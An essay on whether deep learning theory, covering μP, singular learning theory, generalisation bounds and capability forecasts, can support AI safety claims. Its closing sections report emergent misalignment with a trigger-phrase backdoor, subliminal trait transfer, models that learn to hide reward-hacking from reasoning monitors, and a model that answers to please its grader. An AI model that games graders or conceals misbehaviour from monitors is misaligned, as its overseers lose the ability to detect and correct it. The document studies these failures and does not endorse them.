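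A unit that adds up the outputs of *n* units in the layer below shows why this works. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If each weight has a size of about 1/√*n*, the total stays near 1 for any width. The changes made in a training step do not cancel, because they all push the total in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a common learning rule, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so *n* changes shift the total by about *n*η. With a learning rate of 0.001, the shift is about 0.26 in a network 256 units wide and about 4.1 in one 4,096 units wide, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network could be far too large for the wide one.

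Dividing the learning rate for these layers by the width makes a step have the same effect in both networks. In general, the learning rate is η₀ × widthᶜ. The engineer tunes η₀, which doesn't depend on width, and the theory gives the exponent *c*, which depends on the layer and the learning rule. μP sets these exponents and the scale of the starting weights so that the network keeps learning features as its width goes to infinity, which puts it in the rich regime.

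Simon and colleagues illustrate the result with transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2. As the networks got wider, the best learning rate fell under the standard method but stayed nearly constant under μP. The proof applies only in the limit of infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Both the smaller and the larger network also have to be wide enough. Still, engineers can use the theory to choose a learning rate before an expensive run.

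### Different networks that end up alike

The remaining evidence for learning mechanics is that networks with different designs often arrive at similar results. One example comes from *diffusion models*, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When researchers trained diffusion models with different architectures on the same images and gave them the same starting noise, the models produced nearly identical new images.

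This is surprising because a model that removed noise from its training images as accurately as possible would only reproduce those images. Models produce new images because they fall short of that ideal, and different architectures could have fallen short in different ways. Theorists have since predicted much of what these models generate by assuming that the models favour local patterns and adapt to geometric structure in images.

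If such similarity were general, we could use evidence about one model to learn something about others, but how general it is remains uncertain. Networks trained on different tasks seem to develop similar internal representations as they improve, even when one is trained on text and another on images. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which this apparent convergence depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity.

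### How useful is the theory, and for what?

Simon and colleagues include "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among their goals. They hope theory will give regulators a clearer description of what they are regulating and give interpretability research a firmer basis. These are still plans. The results so far concern aggregates such as mean loss, sharpness and the best learning rate, and the researchers behind them explicitly prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds.

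A model's average loss can barely change even when the model gets much worse on the rare events that a safety claim is about. Suppose that on one token in a million, a model's probability for the right answer falls from 37% to 0.0017%. Its loss on that token rises by 10, but its average loss rises by only 0.00001. The gap between the two Chinchilla forecasts above is more than 5,000 times as large as that increase. No plausible improvement in scaling laws would reveal such a change, even if someone's life depended on that token.

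In *Quick Paper Review*, on the Alignment Forum, LawrenceC makes a broader case against the paper, accepting that there may be some theory of deep learning but doubting that it will be broad or useful. One complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The edge of stability is an example, since researchers observed the plateau before they explained it. Simon and colleagues anticipated part of this complaint, noting that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also began as unexplained regularities and that modern deep learning is young. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it does not supply the missing predictions. μP and the exponents for TinyStories and WikiText are better answers, because in both cases the theory gave researchers a specific rule or number to test.

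LawrenceC also argues that the theory has little practical use. The main exception is μP, but according to the review, engineers could have found that rule by experiment or from a much simpler toy model. LawrenceC reports that engineers who train large language models do not find these theories helpful. Simon and colleagues argue in the paper that "local theories" of small parts of the process already help, citing scaling laws, μP, some newer learning rules and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are a questionable example, because engineers discovered them empirically and theorists are still trying to explain them. The two sides flatly disagree about μP. Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, said when it announced the paper that production-scale training of language models now uses the method. Neither side names a model or estimates the savings. LawrenceC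 soon softened the overall verdict and credited the infinite-width work with predictions that had been confirmed in practice.

The most important objection for safety is that learning mechanics offers no way to audit a particular network. LawrenceC sees no hope that it will reveal which algorithm a given model has learned. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They leave the study of a model's internal computations to mechanistic interpretability, but offer to test that field's assumptions, such as the idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal values. Theory could then support audits indirectly by showing when their methods are valid, but this work is still mostly a proposal.

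One reader replied to the *Quick Paper Review* that the failure of such sophisticated mathematics to explain leading models suggests that the important complexity is in the data. LawrenceC was unconvinced and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both kinds of theory. The work on language statistics supports them, because it derives its exponents from the text but has to assume that the network can learn quickly enough.

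### Singular learning theory

A rival approach, *singular learning theory*, is aimed more directly at safety. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, which is used to study which of the many solutions that fit the data a learner will tend toward. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that classical learning theory rests on the wrong assumptions and that a useful replacement will probably build on Watanabe's work.

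The central idea is that some solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights than others. Suppose one solution has a loss of *w*² near its minimum and another has a loss of *w*⁴. The weights that keep the loss below 0.0001 span a range of 0.02 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the ranges shrink in proportion to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4). These exponents are the *learning coefficients* of the two solutions, written λ. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the weights give nearly the same performance, so the solution is in a sense simpler.

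With *n* training examples, a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is the solution's average loss. Take a crude solution with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a more accurate one with a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. The learner prefers the crude solution until it has seen about 49,000 examples and then switches to the accurate one. This kind of abrupt change is why researchers in this school describe training as a series of phase transitions.

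The formula bears on safety when two solutions fit the training data equally well. If the cow classifier could reach the same training loss by relying on shape or on grass, the learner favours the solution with the lower coefficient, even if the developers wanted the other one. To change the outcome, they would have to change the data, for instance by adding pictures of cows on sand. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) proposes using the theory to choose training data that leads to the desired behaviour and to interpret models after training. Hoogland compares the present to the age of steam, when engineers needed a science of their engines to prevent disasters, and thinks the theory could eventually allow precise control over what AI systems can do.

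Engineers train networks with gradient descent, which follows a single path from a random start, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent may therefore stop at a solution that a Bayesian learner would reject. Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as another route to the same goal and expect the two groups to borrow each other's tools. To support a safety claim, researchers would have to show that gradient descent in a large network reaches the solution the formula predicts, and that this solution is safe.

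## Do guarantees about generalisation cover safety?

Learning mechanics and singular learning theory are attempts to predict where training will lead. Statistical learning theory has the more modest aim of proving a limit on how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on its training data, a difference called the *generalisation gap*. Such a limit sounds much closer to a safety claim than a scaling law does. Statisticians have been able to prove these limits for simple models since the 1970s, but the classical limits turned out to be useless for large neural networks.

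### Networks that can memorise anything

Classical guarantees depend on *capacity*, which measures how flexibly a set of models can fit arbitrary data. Straight lines have low capacity. Most sets of a thousand points don't lie close to any straight line, so when one does, this is unlikely to be luck. But if a set of models can fit any data, a good fit is no evidence that the fitted model has learned anything.

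In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers have this problem. They gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that there was nothing to learn. A network with 1.65 million parameters still fitted the labels of all 50,000 training images, but it classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as random guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. The network's capacity was the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference in accuracy on new images.

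The usual remedy for memorisation is *regularisation*, which discourages complicated solutions during training. Two common forms raised the network's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of that accuracy did not depend on them.

Networks like this one are *overparameterised*, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples (about 33 times as many here). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a pattern called *double descent* in how error on new data changes as a model grows. Error first falls, then rises once the model starts fitting noise. It peaks around the size at which the model can just fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model gets larger still. Textbooks used to describe only the first fall and the rise. Mikhail Belkin and co-workers drew attention to the second fall in 2019.

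A tiny model shows how a perfect fit can be harmless. Suppose the model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1) and (102, −100). On the slightly different inputs (1, 0.9), the weights (1, 1) give 1.9, while (102, −100) give 12. Gradient descent starting from zero weights always arrives at (1, 1), because the two training inputs are equal, so every update changes both weights by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues noted that gradient descent favours small weights in linear models generally. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, and the fit with the smallest weights may be smoother than anything a smaller model could represent.

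### A preference for simple solutions

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this required rethinking generalisation. Statisticians traditionally prevented overfitting by restricting what a model could represent. Wilson instead recommends a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, which makes complicated ones less likely without ruling them out. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on higher powers fits orderly data with a smooth curve, but can still use the high powers to fit pure noise. Wilson also used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that is not a neural network, to reproduce Zhang's results for partly corrupted labels.

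Wilson argues that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, even without an added penalty for complexity, because solutions that generalise well occupy far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't. Singular learning theory offers a similar explanation. In one experiment that Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set that fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This is good evidence that gradient descent isn't essential to generalisation, although nobody could search for a large model's weights this way. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity.

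### How compression gives a guarantee

Wilson's formal argument uses bounds that are decades old. Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing *n* training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its error on those examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2*n*ε²).

But training chooses the classifier after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every classifier that training might have chosen. The solution is to describe each classifier as a string of *K* bits, in a code fixed in advance, and to give it a share 2^(−*K*) of the total permitted failure probability δ. In a suitable code these shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ2^(−*K*) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

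$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 32 bits per parameter, Zhang's network takes about 53 million bits to describe. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 19, so the bound on the error is about 1,900%. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no better than guessing. If a classifier for the same images misclassified 5% of its training images and compressed to 1,000 bits, the square root would fall to 0.083, which would guarantee a true error of at most 13.3%.

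The bound also gives the right result for random labels, where capacity measures fail. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces all of them can hardly have a shorter description. With *K* at 166,000, the square root is 1.07, and because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks, which can reduce the number of bits counted in the bound. To show how tight such methods can be, Wilson cites a guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that one network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

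Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the word "simplicity" obscures a gap in this explanation. The classical theorems are about the capacity of a whole set of models, whereas the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. A code that gives one network a short description may give another a long one. Counting parameters isn't a reliable measure of capacity either, since the curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter and infinite capacity. The philosophers accept that compression bounds can be non-vacuous, but point out that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data compress well in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data.

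The objection weakens the explanation more than the guarantee. Once researchers have fixed a code, trained a network and measured *K*, the inequality holds whether or not the world is simple. But they still lack a reason to expect a small *K* before training, which matters for a claim about the next network, though it may not for a claim about one already trained.

### Bounds for language models

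*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. These bounds required training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a severely compressed form that often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for ordinary GPT-2 was vacuous, at 70.76 bits per token, although the model's measured loss was only 4.35.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained much better results by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This let them use publicly available models that write good text, after rounding the weights to two bits each. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the internal features a model uses rather than by its parameters, but its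 bounds are still close to the level of random guessing.

| Model | Guaranteed average loss, bits per token | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form (2023) | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per weight (2024) | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two bits per weight (2024) | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| GPT-2 small, measured by features (2026) | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, measured by features (2026) | 13.60 | 17.97 |

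*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why larger language models generalise better. It derives an upper bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss on new text. Models trained by the Chinchilla recipe have about one parameter for every twenty training tokens, whatever their size. The bound gets tighter as these models grow because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights does less harm. In a typical case, the gap is guaranteed to be at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2 nats.

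That is far below the 11 nats that guessing would give, but still loose. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric mean. Adding the gap lowers the guaranteed probability to about 2%. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the models compress so well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues later described the same problem.

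The guarantees are tighter for *fine-tuning* (further training that adapts an existing model) because only the change to the model needs a short description. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned models on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. Their compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of models fine-tuned in the standard way.

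*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) leaves the network unchanged. It proves a bound on the error rate of a simpler stand-in model, then uses unlabelled data to bound how often the two models disagree. If the stand-in is wrong at most 10% of the time and disagrees with the network at most 3% of the time, the network is wrong at most 13% of the time.

### Will new inputs resemble the old ones?

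Suppose the makers of the driverless tractor prove that its classifier mislabels at most 2% of photographs. To turn this into a safety claim, they must assume that the scenes the tractor meets will come from the same distribution as the photographs. Dietterich (2025), in a talk on machine learning for safety engineering, stresses that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 are narrower still, because they cover new next tokens only after contexts that are already in the data.

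In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues showed how much can depend on this assumption. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of altered image, such as pixelated ones. This problem is called *underspecification* because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many solutions the engineers will get. A compression bound depends only on training error, compressed size and the number of examples, so two copies with the same values get the same guarantee, however differently they behave on pixelated images.

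A network may also remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. A bound on its success in the original levels would have been correct but would not have revealed this flaw. The experiment is only a toy, and its designers changed the conditions specifically to expose the flaw. Still, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward throughout training, so more data of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals.

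### Is a low average error enough?

Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a self-driving truck on a freeway. Compression bounds are far less precise than this. Even if a network took no bits to describe and made no errors on 1.2 trillion independent examples, the number of tokens in the dataset used for LLaMA2, the square root in the formula would be about one in a million. With the sharper formulas that exist for networks with no training errors, reaching one in 100 million would still take about 300 million independent examples. The comparison is rough because hours and examples are different units.

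An average also doesn't show which cases go wrong. The tractor's 2% of errors might be spread over blurred pictures of hedges, or they might include every picture of a person lying down.

For a bound to support a safety claim, the error it limits must also measure the harm the claim is about. Most of the language-model bounds limit how badly a model predicts text, and a model that predicts text well can predict harmful text well too. The researchers who proved the first of these bounds warned that the bounds may miss problems such as bias. In the later work on LLaMA2, the versions fine-tuned for conversation had worse guarantees than the original models, because that training made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests could likewise worsen its guarantee, even if it made the model safer.

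This problem is easier to fix than the others. The formula works for any score with a fixed range, and Zhu and colleagues point out that it need not be the score used in training. A developer could therefore count harmful answers and bound their rate, but only if someone can reliably recognise a harmful answer. Judging whether medical advice is bad or an explanation is deceptive is much harder than checking a sum, which a program can do.

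### What if someone chooses the inputs?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example of what an opponent can do. A classifier recognised a photograph of a panda, but after the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Inputs altered in this way are called *adversarial examples*.

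Such small changes can add up. Suppose a single unit has 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by 0.007. If the directions of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the unit's total moves by about 0.03. If an opponent matches each direction to the sign of the weight, the total moves by 10.5. Random noise will practically never line up like this, so a classifier can have a tiny average error even if almost every photograph has a misclassified near-copy. Mathematicians can sometimes rule out such near-copies for one particular network, but that takes a different kind of proof from a generalisation guarantee.

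A public chatbot will face people who try thousands of prompts until one works, while a self-driving tractor in a private field may have nobody trying to fool it.

### Guarantees for changed conditions

Some recent bounds apply to conditions other than those of training. Zhu and colleagues prove one for a new distribution, provided that the developers have a labelled sample from it that they didn't use to choose the model. The formula then doesn't include the length of the model's description. With 1,000 labelled examples, the guaranteed accuracy is about 4 percentage points below the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

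This is useful, but it is essentially an ordinary test with an error margin, and the developers have to know what the new conditions will be and collect examples from them. The LLaMA2 bounds have a similar advantage in that they are valid even though the researchers did not know what data Meta had trained the models on, because the guarantee applies to the dataset on which they measured the loss. The method of Bazinet and colleagues needs only unlabelled data to compare the two models, but all of its data must come from the same distribution.

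If the tractor spends 1% of its time in conditions that no sample covers, even a guarantee of no errors in the other 99% would leave a possible error rate of 1%, unless the makers have some other reason to expect success in those conditions. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools, but many AI agents work in such environments.

### Does reducing AI risk require theory?

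Belkin argues in *The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk* that reducing AI risk requires machine learning theory. According to Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), Belkin holds that engineers need a more mathematical understanding of modern AI to build safe and robust systems, and that this understanding is achievable despite the systems' apparent complexity.

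CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that control theory has helped engineers validate aircraft and cars with an extremely low chance of failure, while machine learning has no comparable guarantees. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most methods for *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended, work by changing the training data. It concludes that researchers need to understand how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behaviour on new inputs.

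Most of deep learning's successes came from experiment rather than theory, as Nguyen notes, and this history is evidence against Belkin's view. If trial and error produced good translation software, it might also produce safe software, as engineers find and correct failures.

That reply is persuasive for failures that show up in tests and do little damage. It is weaker for failures like the one in the coin game, which stayed hidden until someone moved the coin. Anyone who expects the worst failures of advanced AI to be like this has a good reason to want theory.

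But the theory behind today's guarantees would not have revealed that failure either, since a program that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right can have the same training error and compressed size. Belkin's argument is therefore a stronger reason to study which solution training will select, as singular learning theory also does, than to search for tighter bounds.

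## Can researchers predict what a training run will produce?

Before a long training run, developers want to know what the finished model will be able to do and how it will tend to behave. Scaling laws forecast its average loss quite well, but forecasts of particular abilities work for some tasks and fail for others. Behavioral tendencies are even harder to predict, and some of the most important findings about them surprised researchers. They have also made some correct predictions about these tendencies, but mostly about which way training would push a model rather than how far.

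### From loss to ability

Language models with a lower loss are usually better at practical tasks. For some tasks, the relationship is regular enough that engineers can test a few small models, draw a line through their scores and extend it to predict a larger model's score. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems this way, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

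*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many were predictable. It counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, were too noisy to extrapolate or fell as the models improved.

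The forecasts also depended on choices that seem harmless. To compare the losses of models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure them on a common text. When Lourie and colleagues used web pages for this, two training collections seemed to prepare models equally well for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they used computer code instead, one collection looked much better. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

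The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. They also found that one task, BoolQ, showed no trend in a second study only because the models in that study were too similar to each other.

Forecasts are more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to ability across changes in model size, architecture and the way text is split into tokens, as long as the data did not change. A company scaling up its own training recipe therefore has more reason to trust such a forecast than an outsider comparing models from different companies, though it loses some of that advantage whenever it improves its data.

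### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei and co-workers described what they called *emergent* abilities. On some tasks, small models scored near chance, but scores rose sharply above a certain model size. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't foresee them by testing small models.

Schaeffer and co-workers replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is the accuracy on one step raised to the 50th power.

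| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises gradually from 0.90 to 0.99 goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a new ability appear, even though measurements of single steps would show ordinary progress.

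This explains many of the jumps but does not make them harmless. If the 50 steps are a cyberattack, the victim cares whether the attacker completes all of them. A small error in forecasting the success rate per step also becomes a large error for the whole task. A developer who expected 0.97 per step and got 0.99 would have underestimated the success rate for all 50 steps by almost a factor of three. Real mistakes are not independent, and a model that notices and repairs its own errors can do much better than the rates in the table.

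Changing how an ability is scored does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". So both sides are partly right. An ability can grow smoothly and still surprise people if nobody knew in advance which smaller skill to measure.

### When practice adds an ability

Much of the training of recent models is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a task, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The loss on ordinary text is a poor predictor of what this stage will add.

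Broad trends can still be smooth. The American company Reflection AI trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's abilities kept improving as the company used more compute for RL, with no sign of a plateau. This trend describes results across a whole set of tests and does not show which new skills an RL run will add.

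Researchers have disagreed about whether RL teaches models anything new or only sharpens what they already do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) partly answers this question by finding that both can happen, depending on how often the new behaviour succeeds during training. If it succeeds often enough to pass a threshold, the model discovers the new behaviour and applies it widely; otherwise, the model falls back on what it already did.

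A short calculation shows why a threshold is plausible. Suppose an algorithm compares attempts in groups of 16, and the model succeeds with an unfamiliar action once in 10,000 attempts. About one group in 625 will contain a success. A run with 600 groups will probably contain one success or none, which gives the model very little to learn from, while a run with 60,000 groups will contain about 96. The two runs could use the same model and algorithm and still produce different abilities.

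The evidence comes from a narrow setting in which a model had to learn to change its approach after its own failures in a game. The researchers also began studying OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, but it could not yet play whole games reliably enough for them to test the threshold on it.

### Insecure code and general malice

Developers have no equivalent of a scaling law for a model's dispositions. The best-known demonstration is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026.

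Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned violence, politics or the future of humanity. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as intended. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humanity, and sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

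The 20% applies to questions that the team selected, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary conversation.

The control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Other models were fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in their training examples the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. These models did not become misaligned either, although only the apparent intention behind the code had changed. In another version, the training data included insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

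Because a result like this can seem obvious afterwards, the team asked other researchers before publication to judge how surprising various possible results would be. The respondents found the real ones highly surprising. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, describes this as a failure by experts to predict the result. That description is fair, although a surprise rating is weaker evidence than a written probability. Even so, safety researchers did badly on one of the few direct tests of how well they can anticipate the effects of training.

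Even after publication, the summary from Nature Asia said that how the behaviour spreads from one task to another "remains unclear".

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Betley's training data contained something bad, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that does not mention it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also found it in a small open model. Another team reproduced it in a different open model.

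Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ_T. The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on some input. If *J* describes how that output changes as each weight changes, the teacher's output has moved by about *J*Δ_T. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

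$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\top} J \Delta_T$$

where α is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. To compare the two directions, multiply the steps together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it expresses a preference for cats, the student's step will not increase that loss, at least for small steps.

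The two-weight model from the previous section shows how this happens. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Suppose both weights start at zero in both teacher and student, and training the teacher to like cats raises its *w*₁ to 1. The student is then trained to copy the teacher on the input (1, 1), where the teacher's output is 1. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally until they reach 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's change in *w*₁ from an input that had nothing specifically to do with cats.

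The argument depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. If they don't, the student's *J* differs from the teacher's, and the product can have either sign. This fits the experiments, in which the effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

The theorem assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, so it does not cover the cat-loving teacher above, which had only received an instruction. It also does not predict the size of the effect. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The theorem could be correct even if the effect is too weak to notice under other kinds of fine-tuning. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results for its models are hard to interpret.

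Inspecting the training data may not be enough for a developer to predict what a model will learn. A person could read every number in the student's data and find nothing about cats.

### A warning that came true

Researchers have also had successes. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment on a model that cheated at programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to do so. When they penalised the model for those thoughts, it learned to stop writing them down but kept cheating. They warned other developers against training models this way. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept some loss of performance as a "monitorability tax".

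Google later tested the warning by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, the model's use of terms related to cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

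If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its written reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only that reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. There, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence that it also caused the extra cheating is weaker, because other parts of the training might have done so. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Still, the warning was right about the direction of the change, and it was made well over a year earlier at a different company.

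*Fixed or just hidden?* explains the pattern with a theory borrowed from evolutionary biology. A model's behaviours vary, some earn more reward than others, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more common. For example, honest work might earn an average reward of 0.8, open cheating 0.5 after the penalty, and cheating that the monitor misses 1. In this example, each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

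| Behaviour | At the start | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 97.3% | 38.2% |
| Open cheating | 49.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Hidden cheating | 0.1% | 1.8% | 61.8% |

The penalty appears very successful after ten rounds, but after thirty, most of the model's behaviour is undetected cheating. Although these numbers are invented, the theory does predict the delay. Hidden misbehaviour is rare at first, so a fix may work for some time before it fails. A developer who stops testing after ten rounds would wrongly conclude that the penalty is a lasting fix.

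The paper acknowledges that the comparison with evolution has limits. Models have no genes, and their behaviours depend on the same weights, so training that affects one behaviour can change others. Gradient descent can also create a new way around the monitor, which makes the problem worse than the table suggests.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

In the coin game from the previous section, researchers discovered the program's real goal by moving the coin. A language model's goal may be similarly ambiguous. A model whose goal is to do what the user asks will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score from its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the user asks for.

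Some models show signs of the second kind of motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in a model's training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

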